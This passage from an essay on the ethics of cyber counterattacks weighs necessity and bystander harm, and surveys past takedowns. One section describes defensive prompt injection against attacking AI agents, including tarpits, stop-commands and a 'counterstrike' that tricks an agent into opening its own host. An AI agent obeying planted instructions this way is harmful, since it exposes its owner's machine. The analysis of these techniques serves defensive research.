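On McMahan's account, liability varies with the degree of responsibility, so a less responsible owner loses less protection. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, describes people at the low end as "minimally responsible" threateners. They include people who take part in a morally risky activity while believing, reasonably but wrongly, that it will do no harm. The travel agency whose booking agent read a hidden command on a web page might fit this description. It took normal precautions, but it chose to let an agent with access to tools read pages that anyone could have written.

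If that is enough for some liability, many organisations have it, including the defenders. The pharmacy let someone steal its accountant's login, and it runs an agent that an outsider might hijack. Liability is also partly comparative. McMahan holds that when one of two people must suffer a harm that can't be divided, it should fall on the more responsible one. A pharmacy that has been as careless as the clinic can't claim much priority over the clinic on this basis.

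Even real negligence removes only part of an owner's protection. Suppose an owner is liable to a certain amount of harm, but stopping the attack requires more. Under what McMahan calls a "combined justification", the owner's liability justifies the first part, and the defender must justify the rest as the lesser evil, just as if the owner were innocent. The negligent dentist might be liable to an afternoon offline and the cost of cleaning up the server, but losing the whole appointment book goes well beyond that. The patients were not negligent, so their protection doesn't change.

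A defending agent also usually can't tell from outside whether an owner was careless. The intruder may have used a flaw that the owner had ignored for months or one that nobody had discovered. Carelessness is therefore a better basis for deciding afterwards who should pay for the damage than for choosing a response during the attack.

### Entering an innocent machine to trace an attacker

Himma discusses invasive traceback, a much gentler act than wiping a server. To find where an attack started, the tracer enters each machine it passed through in turn. This need not damage anything, but it is still a trespass against the machines' owners. Himma asks whether either of two widely accepted principles could justify a private victim in doing this.

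The Defense Principle permits proportionate force when necessary to repel an attack or prevent harm from it. A traceback only identifies the attacker, which does not repel the attack or prevent harm. With the technology of the time, it also worked only while the attack continued, so the tracer had a reason not to stop the attack.

Despite its name, the Necessity Principle is a lesser-evil justification. It permits someone to infringe an innocent person's right when this is reasonably likely to achieve a significantly greater good that can't be achieved any other way. In Himma's example, an attacker stands on an absent neighbour's land and throws petrol bombs at a house with a child inside. The child's parent may run onto the neighbour's land to stop the attacker.

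Himma thinks that catching criminals is important enough to outweigh a simple digital trespass, and that the police are usually too slow to do it. But he objects that tracebacks rarely work. A competent attacker goes through several layers of hijacked machines, and each layer lowers the chance of reaching the source. A victim who trespasses on these machines with so little chance of finding the attacker wrongs their owners.

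He also argues that a victim may act under either principle only with adequate reason to believe that its requirements are met, and that being right by luck is not enough. He argues that a private victim cannot reliably estimate the chance of a disaster, such as a chain of counterattacks among companies or an intrusion into North Korean government computers that inflames a nuclear dispute. *Targeting the innocent* (Himma, 2004) applies the same reasoning to countermeasures that do damage.

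The claim about success rates concerns the tools of 2004, and Himma says that better ones could change the conclusion. AI agents can now sort through an attacker's traces in hours, as Hugging Face's did. But this doesn't obviously make tracebacks more likely to succeed, because fast analysis doesn't help when the records are on somebody else's machine. A comparison of evidence that the two companies already held finally identified OpenAI.

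The argument from unpredictable disasters would rule out too much. A victim who does nothing can't reliably estimate the worst outcome either, since the stolen records might end up with a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service. If people had to estimate remote catastrophes before acting, they could justify doing very little. A weaker version of the argument seems right, though: anyone who wants to enter someone else's property should have to show that it is likely to help, rather than the owner having to show that it will hurt.

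Lin examines an opposing argument that people gave up the use of force in exchange for the state's protection, so some of that power may return to them if the state fails to protect them from hackers. This is a plausible reason to let the pharmacy act against the criminal, but it gives the pharmacy no power over the clinic, which made the same exchange and which the state also failed to protect. Lin takes no side in the paper, but in a later comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *When Companies Get Hacked, Should They Be Allowed to Hack Back?*, he calls it "much too premature" to allow hacking back, even if it isn't immoral, without a clear process for authorising or reviewing it.

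### Comparing responses

Besides judging whether a particular harm is acceptable, a defender usually has to choose among several responses. Necessity, the rule against doing more harm than the threat requires, applies to that choice.

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, shows that this rule is too simple and revises it. The defender has to count harm to everyone, not only to the attacker, and give more weight to harm to bystanders. The defender's choice should be judged on the evidence a reasonable person would have had at the time. If a hidden button would have raised a barrier between you and a murderer, but you had no way of knowing about it, killing her may still have been necessary.

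The most important change concerns the chance of success. Suppose disarming the murderer works half the time and shooting her works nine times out of ten. A rule that minimises harm would require you to try to disarm her, even if that worked only one time in ten. A rule that lets you maximise your chance of survival would let you kill her even if that improved your chance by only five percentage points. Lazar concludes that no fixed threshold works. The defender has to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the extra harm the more harmful one would prevent justifies the extra harm it risks.

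These standards are slightly different for a defending agent than for a person. A technician woken at night might reasonably not think of the cloud company's abuse desk. An agent that can find the desk's address in a second has less of an excuse, so more options count as available to it. It also can't assume that nobody uses the server just because it doesn't know who does. As Denning and Strawser point out, most attacks come through machines that have themselves been attacked, and a reasonable defender would know this.

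To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the intruder threatens to cost the pharmacy $200,000. Blocking prevents 60% of the loss and harms no bystander. Having the cloud company suspend the server prevents 85%, with a 10% chance of $2,000 of harm to bystanders. Wiping the server prevents 95%, with a 20% chance of $300,000 of harm to bystanders. For simplicity, bystanders include both the clinic and its patients.

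| Response | Loss the pharmacy still suffers | Expected harm to bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Suspension by the cloud company | $30,000 | $200 | $30,200 |
| Wiping the server | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |

Suspension has by far the lowest total and is also the better option in pairwise comparisons. It saves the pharmacy $50,000 more than blocking and adds $200 of expected harm to others. Wiping would save $20,000 more than suspension but add $59,800 of expected harm, so it fails the necessity test. The pharmacy may also stop at blocking and accept the larger loss, because on Lazar's account a harmless option doesn't have to pass the test.

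Now suppose that nobody at the cloud company answers, so suspension is unavailable. Wiping saves the pharmacy $70,000 more than blocking does, at an expected cost to bystanders of $60,000. Wiping is therefore better by $10,000 if a dollar that the pharmacy takes from the clinic is no worse than a dollar that the thief takes from the pharmacy. But if each dollar of bystander harm counts for more than about $1.17 of the pharmacy's losses (70,000 ÷ 60,000), blocking is better.

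That weight measures how much worse it is to inflict a loss on someone who isn't liable than to fail to prevent an equal loss. McMahan gives no number, but a requirement that the harm prevented be "substantially greater" surely means more than a 17% margin. The weight should probably be higher when the defender uses the harm as a means, and perhaps lower when the defender can and will pay for the damage. Carelessness changes the result less than one might expect. If the clinic's negligence made it liable for the first $50,000 of the damage, and that part were excluded, the expected harm would fall to $50,000 and the break-even weight would rise only to 1.4.

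Proportionality can't replace necessity, because the proportionality test only compares wiping the server with not defending the pharmacy at all. On the same figures, wiping prevents $190,000 of loss and causes $60,000 of expected harm, so it passes unless the weight is above about 3.17. With a weight of 2, wiping would be proportionate but still wrong, because the pharmacy could block the intruder instead.

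The calculation depends heavily on figures that a real defender would have to guess. If the chance of harming bystanders were 24% instead of 20%, blocking would come out better even on the plain sum. The pharmacy would also be guessing in its own favour, and the clinic would have no chance to correct the guess.

Average harm also doesn't show how severe the worst case is. Wiping the server harms no bystander in four cases out of five, but in the fifth it does $300,000 of damage, more than the thief could have done to the pharmacy. A defending agent that works from averages would take this risk every time, putting a different business at risk each time.

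Finally, the sum includes only financial losses. A refund doesn't cover the harm to a patient with an abscess who loses an appointment, and the server might have belonged to a hospital ward instead of a dentist. Denning and Strawser are generally permissive, but they make an exception for systems on which lives depend. They add that an action may be impermissible if the defender can't reasonably estimate its effects.

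## Decoys and planted instructions that turn an attacking agent against itself

Blocking an intruder or suspending its server works much the same way whether the intruder is a person or a program, but planted instructions work only on AI agents. An agent's model reads the output of each step to choose the next, and during an intrusion much of that output comes from the victim's computers. The victim can therefore plant text there that steers the agent. Here the defender is using the technique that outsiders use to hijack legitimate agents, called prompt injection.

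In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Heckel (2024) placed honeypots among the targets of attacking agents and found that text planted on them could derail the attacks. Heckel called this "defensive prompt injection". Reworr and Volkov tried a milder approach the same year. They put a honeypot on the public internet and used planted text and timing analysis to detect which visitors were AI agents, according to *Optional Traps* (2026). Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) describe a more aggressive system, Mantis, in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*.

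### How Mantis works

Mantis runs fake services alongside a machine's real ones, such as a file server that lets anyone log in without a password and a web login page with a common type of flaw. Attacking agents tend to try these early. Each decoy behaves normally until a visitor does something that counts as exploiting it, such as using the flaw to get past the login page. Its next reply contains instructions for the visitor's model, hidden so that a person reading it would normally not see them.

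One reason to wait until then is that someone who has just exploited a flaw probably means harm. Another is that an agent that seems to be making progress is easier to steer.

The defender decides in advance what the instructions should achieve:

- The tarpit sends the agent to search an endless tree of invented folders with tempting names. A single listing can contain thousands of entries, all of which the agent's model has to read, so the search also runs up a bill.
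- The counterstrike gets the agent to run a command that opens its own host to the defender. The defender could then gather intelligence, seize the machine or use it to enter the rest of the attacker's network.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese tested Mantis against three attacking agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran each setup ten times, on three practice machines that a training company rates "very easy". The agents broke in six to ten times out of ten without Mantis and at most once with it. In about 95% of the defended runs, the agent ended up in the tarpit or opened its host to the defender.

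Easy machines were a sensible choice, because the failure of an agent that would have failed anyway is little evidence that a defence works. The best of the three agents never broke into two harder machines, even with Mantis switched off. But every visitor in the experiment was an attacker, so the results don't show what Mantis would do to an innocent visitor.

The results also weaken the case for the counterstrike. The tarpit protected the machines about as well, and by the time either defense takes effect, the agent is busy with a decoy and isn't touching real data. Taking over the other machine therefore fails the necessity test for a defender that only wants to protect itself. Police investigating a criminal group might want to take over that machine, but they would need a different justification.

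It could be said in the counterstrike's favour that the defender never breaks in, since the agent opens the door itself. This is a weak excuse, because tricking a program doesn't obtain the consent of the person who owns the computer. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, regard such methods as a form of hack-back and consider them unsuitable for general use. (Whether they are legal depends on national laws about entering other people's computers.)

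### Results on newer models

The models in the Mantis tests are now more than two years old, but agents were still easy to fool in 2025. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Rynning and Pornillos used malicious servers to hijack AI security-testing tools. They reported a 100% success rate across 14 variants of prompt injection.

By June 2026, Mantis's lead author had a much lower opinion of planted instructions. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) calls them "mostly ineffective" because modern models reliably recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* supports this with an experiment from November. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacked a server containing a standard planted text asking them to name their underlying model. None of the 30 runs produced the right name. The agents often replied, but with a blank, a placeholder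 or a false name that the text had supplied. They also recognised the text as prompt injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent concluded that it was in a trap, and one agent warned other agents in its report.

This experiment used a published text, so a custom-written one might do better. The AI Now Institute's 2026 demonstration also shows that prompt injection can still turn popular agents against their users. So planted instructions sometimes work, but a defender can't rely on them, and a failed attempt reveals to the attacker that the machine is a decoy.

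Deception without planted instructions has remained more effective. The June paper describes a newer decoy of this kind that, in 97.8% of runs, led security-testing agents to give up control of the environments they worked in. As a response, it has the same problems as the Mantis counterstrike, and its victims could easily be innocent, since many people use these agents for legitimate testing.

Attackers are adapting to decoys in general. In *Rouxii* (2026), Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis gave an attacking agent a list of clues for recognising honeypots. Its rate of correct identifications rose from 19% to 97%, according to *Say Shibboleth*. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues taught agents when to abandon a suspicious machine and use their computing budget on another.

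### Telling every agent to stop

A website can also skip the decoy and simply publish text that tells any agent reading it to stop. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, a paper since revised to cover newer models, tested several such texts. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details, and put the text on the second page each agent opened. They also gave agents running on GPT-5.2 a set of 250 innocent tasks. These are the results for that model:

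| Text on the page | Harmful tasks stopped at once | Innocent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Text that an automated search had refined | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Character strings optimised on another model | 6.1% | 48.4% |

None of these texts comes close to passing the discrimination test. The handwritten command stopped about half of the harmful tasks and nearly all of the harmless ones.

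The other models varied widely. Real attackers would probably do better than these figures suggest, because they can tell their agents to ignore such text. When Lee and colleagues tested this, excluding runs in which the model had already refused by itself, the average success rate across models fell from 62.9% to 7.7% for the handwritten command and from 56.8% to 16.4% for the refined text. The operator of an innocent assistant has little reason to give it this instruction. Model quality may create a similar bias, since an attacker with the latest model is likely to notice planted text that an older shopping assistant obeys. Planted instructions therefore select the agents that are easiest to manipulate, which are not necessarily the hostile ones.

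Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on pages where agents can do the most harm, such as those for payments and bulk downloads. This would affect fewer innocent agents, but a customer's assistant still has to visit the payment page to pay for a prescription. Their longer-term proposal is better. A website would use an authenticated channel to state rules that visiting agents must follow, so an honest agent could learn what it may do without guessing whether hidden text is a trick. A hostile agent could ignore the rules, so the site would still need other defences.

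### What exploiting a decoy proves

Mantis is more selective than a stop-instruction because it acts only on visitors that exploit a decoy. The reasoning is that nobody has a legitimate use for a honeypot, so, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) states, "any interaction is definitionally adversarial". That paper applies the principle to a defender's own agents by giving an agent fake tools that no proper task requires and treating any call to one as proof that someone has hijacked the agent. A confused model might also call the wrong tool, but the owner knows what the agent is supposed to be doing and can pause it, so a mistake does little harm.

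The principle is less convincing when the visitor is a stranger, who doesn't know that the service is a decoy. A real service of the same kind might have legitimate users, so the strength of the evidence depends on what the visitor did. Mantis's fake file server reacts to an anonymous login, which has long been the normal way to download files from public archives. A research crawler cataloguing open servers could set it off without doing anything wrong. Breaking through a login page is much better evidence, because hardly anyone does that by accident. Mantis can also plant hidden hints that a decoy is vulnerable, which weakens the evidence somewhat because the visitor might not otherwise have tried to exploit it.

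Even a deliberate break-in doesn't show that the agent's owner is guilty. The pharmacy might hire a security company to test its defenses with agents that behave exactly as attackers would. The pharmacy can give its defending agent a list of the testers' accounts and addresses, but it may not know about a test that its cloud company has ordered.

Hijacked agents are a harder problem because they are in fact attacking. If the travel agency's hijacked booking agent breaks into the decoy, Mantis correctly identifies it as hostile and then gains access to the travel agency's computer. The machine an agent runs on may also belong to someone other than its operator. In July 2026, for example, a counterstrike might have given Hugging Face control of the Modal customer's container.

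Exploiting a well-designed decoy therefore justifies cutting off the visitor's access, but not damaging a computer that might belong to anyone.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms if attackers are rare enough. Suppose a company receives a million visits from AI agents, 1,000 of them hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile visits (950). The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,000.

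| Harmless visits wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 9% |
| 0.01% | 950 | About 100 | 950 ÷ 1,050, or about 90% |

Catching more attackers would barely make the alarms more reliable. With a 1% false alarm rate, even if a detector caught all 1,000 hostile visits, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

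Decoys reduce false alarms because a harmless visitor has to do two unlikely things to cause one. If one in a hundred harmless visitors enters the decoy, and one in a hundred of those does something that looks like an exploit, the false alarm rate is 0.01%. This is the best argument for Mantis's trigger event, but it doesn't apply to the file server, where logging in alone counts as the exploit.

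Authorised testers don't fit this calculation, because they exploit decoys on purpose. Suppose 500 of the harmless visits come from testers that the company has failed to put on its list, and the decoy catches 95% of them. That adds 475 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 90% to about 62%.

The accuracy a detector needs depends on the response. At 90%, closing the connection on every flagged visitor would inconvenience about 100 harmless agents and stop 950 hostile ones, which is easily proportionate. Breaking into every flagged visitor's host would mean about 100 break-ins against people whose agents had done nothing wrong. Some of the 950 correct alarms would also come from hijacked agents with innocent owners.

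To establish an error rate as low as 0.01%, a defender would need about 30,000 harmless visits without a false alarm. This follows from the rule of thumb that if a detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, sent a harmless crawler to their decoy system after each of 117 attacks, and the system never mistook it for a confirmed attacker. This is encouraging, but an error rate as high as 2.5% could also produce that result. At that rate, fewer than 4% of the alarms in the example would be correct. The crawler also only followed links, while real visitors log in, search and upload files.

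### Who pays for wasted computation

A tarpit damages nobody's computer, but someone has to pay for the time the agent spends in it. Few people would object if a criminal is billed through their own account with a model provider. But if the account is stolen, its owner may get the bill, and if the criminal has hijacked a travel agency's agent, the agency pays. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on stolen computing time, the machine's owner pays.

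How much a tarpit costs an agent's owner has little to do with the owner's guilt. In the Mantis tests, agents that repeatedly sent their recent results back to the model cost more to trap than an agent that summarised them, and an agent with a small input limit cost the least. A hijacked assistant with a long memory could therefore cost its innocent owner more than a criminal's simple tool costs the criminal. The tests covered only the first ten rounds, although the tarpit is meant to hold an agent indefinitely.

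One advantage of a tarpit over blocking is that it keeps this copy of the agent from moving on to another company. A defender could get much of this benefit at less risk to innocent owners by answering slowly instead of sending thousands of folder names, because waiting uses up an agent's time but little of its model budget. The defender could also release each visitor after a set period. A loss of a few dollars would be hard to call excessive even if the visitor was a hijacked assistant, but a bill that grows all weekend might be excessive.

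### The comparison with landmines

Planted text is uncomfortably similar to landmines. The person who lays a mine doesn't choose its victim, and the mine harms soldiers and farmers alike. Mines also stay in the ground after a war, and planted text can stay on a server after an attack. Planted text can also spread, because a search engine or data collector may copy the page. An agent could then read the instructions elsewhere even after the defender has deleted the original.

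The comparison fits stop-instructions on public pages best, since they affect any agent that reads them. If the pharmacy put one on its order page, a customer's assistant might stop halfway through renewing a prescription. Mantis is more selective because it sends instructions only to visitors that set off the decoy. The comparison is rather unfair to the tarpit, since wasting a few dollars of computation is far less serious than losing a leg. It is fairer to the counterstrike, which automatically breaks into a computer that nobody has identified.

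Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off, but the ban doesn't cover devices that a soldier detonates after seeing the target. A similar distinction would be useful for decoys. A decoy could automatically raise an alarm and restrict the visitor's access, but do nothing outside the defender's network until someone has checked who is at the other end. The defender should record every planted text, keep it off pages that ordinary visitors use, and remove it when it is no longer needed.

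### Decoys that give no orders

Defenders can get many of the same benefits without planting instructions. *Optional Traps* uses ordinary fake assets and a "canary" credential, a false login that raises an alarm when used. It avoids hidden instructions so that the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to them. The pharmacy could leave such a login in a script and cancel the accountant's access as soon as anyone used it. *Rouxii* also describes a 2025 system by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues that used fake credentials and loops to exploit models' biases and limited memory. The system reportedly protected all eleven practice machines in its tests, mostly without prompt injection.

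A decoy can also help identify the attacker's software. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* are fake services that make a visitor fill in forms before it gets what it wants. One form asks which model is making the request, presenting the question as a routine technical requirement. This obtained the right name in 14 of 15 runs, while planted instructions obtained it in none of 30. Other forms ask for short pieces of writing, because models differ in style. The researchers used the stated name and the writing together to pick the right model from 15 candidates in at least 90% of runs. When they told agents to give a false name, most did, but the researchers could still identify the model from its writing alone in 77% of the runs where the agent lied.

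This places very little burden on an innocent visitor, and the pharmacy could learn from it which provider to contact, if there is one, but not who the operator is. A small deployment of the traps on the internet has already recorded real attack attempts, including one by a model the researchers had not tested.

Roh and colleagues' system does more to protect the target. Before any attack, an AI model reads a web application's source code and plans decoys to suit it. When a visitor uses a fake password, opens a decoy page or attacks a part of the application that the plan marks as risky, a router sends the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets. The visitor can keep attacking the copy without reaching the real data.

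Roh and colleagues tested this defence on 40 web applications with known critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of them without it and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. In about half of the ARTEX runs with decoys, the attack succeeded on the decoy copy while the real application remained intact.

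The researchers didn't test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well, which matters for judging whether the response was necessary. They also let the router treat all of an attacker's traffic as coming from one visitor, but a real attacker could return under a new address. The response does well on discrimination because everything happens on the defender's own systems. However, an attacker could still act elsewhere on what it finds. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, so fake records should never contain a real person's details or the address of someone else's server.

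A mistake could also hurt a legitimate user. If the router wrongly diverted a pharmacy customer to the copy, the customer might order medicine there, receive a confirmation and wait for a parcel that nobody has sent. The router never moves a visitor back to the real site by itself, so Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release people.

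## Damage to bystanders in past counterattacks and takedowns

The pharmacy example used invented figures, but there are real cases to study. For more than twenty years, people have entered, repaired and disabled strangers' computers in the name of defence, some with a judge's permission and others on their own. They were targeting worms, spammers and ordinary malware, and neither side used AI agents, so we can learn more from these cases about methods of response than about AI. Several of the operations caused no known harm to bystanders, but one cut off nearly two million of them.

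### Counterattacks without permission

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released another worm, Welchia, to clean up after it. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. The author also programmed it to delete itself once the computer's clock reached 2004.

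Most of the damage from Welchia came from its search for machines to repair. Each copy of the worm sent test messages to find which addresses had computers, and so many copies did this at once that they clogged their networks. Welchia slowed the US Navy and Marine Corps's shared network, disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and took down, for several hours, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Owners could remove the worm from their computers, but that did not undo the delays to passengers and visa applicants. There is no agreed count of the computers it entered.

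In 2017, a program called BrickerBot deliberately damaged insecure internet-connected devices. The year before, criminals had assembled huge botnets, networks of hijacked machines under common control, from insecure cameras and routers. BrickerBot's anonymous author wanted to keep criminals from using such devices. The program logged in with unchanged default passwords, overwrote the device's storage and cut its connection, which often left it useless. The author said that it tried to secure each device first and destroyed it only if that failed. The author also claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by the end of the year, but nobody has verified that figure. Customers of Sierra Tel, a small telephone company in California, lost internet access until the company replaced or repaired their modems, and the author claimed responsibility.

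Welchia's author presumably didn't want the networks to clog, whereas BrickerBot destroyed bystanders' property as a means of protecting other people, which even Denning and Strawser would rarely allow. Many of the devices' owners had been careless, but the manufacturers that shipped thousands of devices with the same password were arguably more careless.

Blue Security, an Israeli company, fought spam without entering anybody's computer. Its program, Blue Frog, ran on the machines of about half a million members. Whenever a member received spam, the program sent an opt-out request to the website the spam advertised, and so many requests arriving together could overwhelm the site. In May 2006 a spammer retaliated by flooding Blue Security's website with traffic. The company pointed its web address at its blog, which another company, Six Apart, hosted. The flood then knocked out Six Apart's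 blogging services TypePad and LiveJournal, which had millions of users, for several hours. Blue Security closed two weeks later, saying that it didn't want to be responsible for an escalating conflict.

The spammer deserves most of the blame, but Blue Security's decision exposed Six Apart to the attack. A defender that had checked only its own software for side effects would have missed this danger.

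### The seizure of No-IP's domains

In 2014 Microsoft, unlike the people behind Welchia and BrickerBot, acted under a court order. It was trying to stop two related families of malware whose controllers used No-IP, a service that gives a fixed name, called a hostname, to a computer whose numerical address keeps changing. People use these hostnames to reach a home camera or a small company's server. Microsoft listed more than 18,400 hostnames as malicious. To block them, it took over the 23 domains they belonged to, intending to pass all other traffic through to its proper destination.

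The next day, *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (Ullrich, 2014) reported that Microsoft was apparently unable to filter and answer all the queries. According to No-IP (2014), the domains contained nearly 5 million hostnames, and the seizure cut off 1.8 million innocent customers. That is nearly 100 customers for each hostname Microsoft was targeting. A No-IP manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that only a little more than 2,000 of the listed hostnames were still active, so the ratio may have been worse.

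Microsoft and No-IP disagree about how long the outage lasted. Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014) reproduces Microsoft's statement that "some customers" had temporarily lost service and that it had restored everything by six the next morning. No-IP says that Microsoft gave the domains back after two days because it couldn't restore the service. Returning the domains reversed the seizure, but it couldn't reverse the disruption during the hours when a shop's website or a security camera was unreachable.

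The judge had found good cause to believe that No-IP's parent company, Vitalwerks, was itself breaking the law. When the companies settled nine days after the seizure, Microsoft said it was confident that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved. EFF, a digital-rights group, blames the procedure, because No-IP didn't know about the case and the judge heard only Microsoft's side. This seems right, since No-IP could have told the court how many people used the domains and how much traffic to expect. It could also have blocked the hostnames itself, but it says Microsoft never asked. If so, the seizure failed the necessity test even before the technical problems began, because a request to No-IP might have achieved the same result without an outage.

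### Removing malware under a warrant

US authorities have also had court permission to act directly on large numbers of infected computers. Their best-documented operations sent the command through the malware itself. A computer without the malware can't receive the command, so much of the discrimination comes from the delivery method.

In the 2011 Coreflood operation, the government's substitute servers sent infected computers a command to stop the malware. The command worked only until a computer restarted, so the servers had to repeat it each time. This was inconvenient, but it let the government undo a mistake by switching the servers off. Identified owners could also opt out, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*.

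The U.S. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) lists three airports, a police department and about twenty hospitals or health companies among the owners of computers infected with Coreflood, so caution was sensible. One hospital network found the malware on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had stopped running, the network's staff could investigate and make repairs without also having to stop data loss.

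The memorandum also contains something close to a comparison group. The court's order covered only the United States, so infected computers abroad received no stop command. In ten days, signals from infected American computers fell by nearly 90%, and those from abroad fell by more than 75%. The government did not know for certain why the American figure was better, and pointed out that it had also notified more victims there. But most of the fall happened even where nobody sent a command. A likely reason is that seizing the control servers stopped Coreflood from updating itself, which let antivirus companies catch up. The least intrusive part of the operation may therefore have done most of the good. (The signals are only a rough measure, since one computer could send several a day, and the last day counted was Good Friday, when many offices were shut.)

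The FBI later deleted Coreflood from infected computers, but only if their owners agreed in writing. The consent form included a warning of "unanticipated consequences, including damage to the infected computers" (quoted in Redmondmag's *Feds To Remove Coreflood*, 2011). According to Krebs on Security (2011), the FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 organisations and other victims, none of whom reported ill effects.

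Ten years later the FBI deleted malicious code from servers without first asking their owners. In early 2021 hackers had used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install web shells, small programs that let an intruder return and run commands on the server. Microsoft and the government published warnings and removal tools, and owners cleaned up thousands of servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of March. The FBI thought most of the remaining owners were unlikely to find the web shells or lacked the skill to remove them.

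The FBI's warrant application, published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), describes a narrow operation. Agents would connect to each web shell, enter its password, copy the shell as evidence and send a command to delete one file at one exact location. They had tested the command on an FBI server, where it affected nothing else, and had briefed an outside expert. The warrant did not let them copy anything else or change how the servers hosting the web shells worked.

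Because the operation was so narrow, servers could remain vulnerable or infected afterwards. The Justice Department acknowledged that the operation didn't patch the flaws or look for other malware that hackers might have installed through the web shells. An owner who couldn't find one malicious file probably couldn't find any others either. The FBI emailed owners or asked their internet providers to notify them, so the remaining repairs depended on someone reading the message.

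PlugX raised the same question of how much to clean up. A group of hackers working for the Chinese government had used this malware for years, and one version spread through USB drives. By 2023, its makers had largely lost control of that version, and the French security company Sekoia had taken over one of its control addresses. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024), a talk on the botnet, reports that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses were contacting that address each day. It also warns that someone could repurpose a botnet that seems dead, and gives an example of a takeover that cost $7, so leaving the malware in place was risky.

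PlugX already contained a command to delete itself. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* says the FBI tested this command and French police controlled the server that could send it. The server would request each infected computer's internet address, then send the command only to computers in the United States. Judges issued nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, and the Justice Department put the total at about 4,258 computers and networks.

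Elsewhere, each government decided for itself whether to remove the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data about their infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the malware and ten did so. The campaign sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, about eleven per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because some were reinfected.

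Reinfection was foreseeable. Sekoia had also worked out a more intrusive method, which would run new code on each computer to clean any USB drive plugged into it and restore the owner's files. The campaign mainly used the simpler command to reduce the risk of damage. Neither method could reach an infected drive that was not plugged in, and SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* notes that even the more intrusive one might not have removed the worm completely.

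### Larger operations in 2026

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that together had hijacked more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). It was the year's largest takedown by number of devices, but the authorities hardly needed to touch the devices themselves. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes the American part as a disruption of the control infrastructure. The takedown dealt with the same kinds of device as BrickerBot but did far less harm to their owners. It also left the devices as they were, so another criminal could recruit any that remained insecure.

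Sality, the target of an operation at the end of August, was harder to shut down this way because its infected computers passed commands directly to one another. Markovic (2026), in *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run*, puts the botnet at more than 15,000 machines. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike used a "sinkhole", which diverts a botnet's communications to computers the defenders control. Governments seized related domains at the same time, and a non-profit organisation, the Shadowserver Foundation, worked with internet providers to identify victims.

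Two other operations changed bystanders' equipment. In April the FBI sent commands to routers that Russian military intelligence had reconfigured to intercept people's traffic. The commands collected evidence, restored the proper settings and closed the route the hackers had used. The Justice Department said the government had tested the commands extensively on the affected models, and owners could reverse the changes with the reset button. In November the authorities removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hijacked WordPress sites, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). A hacked website on a rented server is quite close to the dental clinic's situation.

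The router operation also closed the intruders' way in, which the FBI had left open when it removed the web shells. The Justice Department had already done something similar in 2024, when it reversibly changed routers' firewall rules to counter another Russian botnet. Closing the way in makes the benefit last longer, but it means changing settings that an owner might rely on, and could, for example, stop an owner from managing a router remotely. Officials reported no such trouble in April, but they didn't say how many routers they had targeted, as MeriTalk noted, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

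### Stuxnet and NotPetya

State attacks vary more, because some of their designers tried hard to limit the damage and others apparently didn't care. Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread by themselves through civilian computers, though neither was a defensive response.

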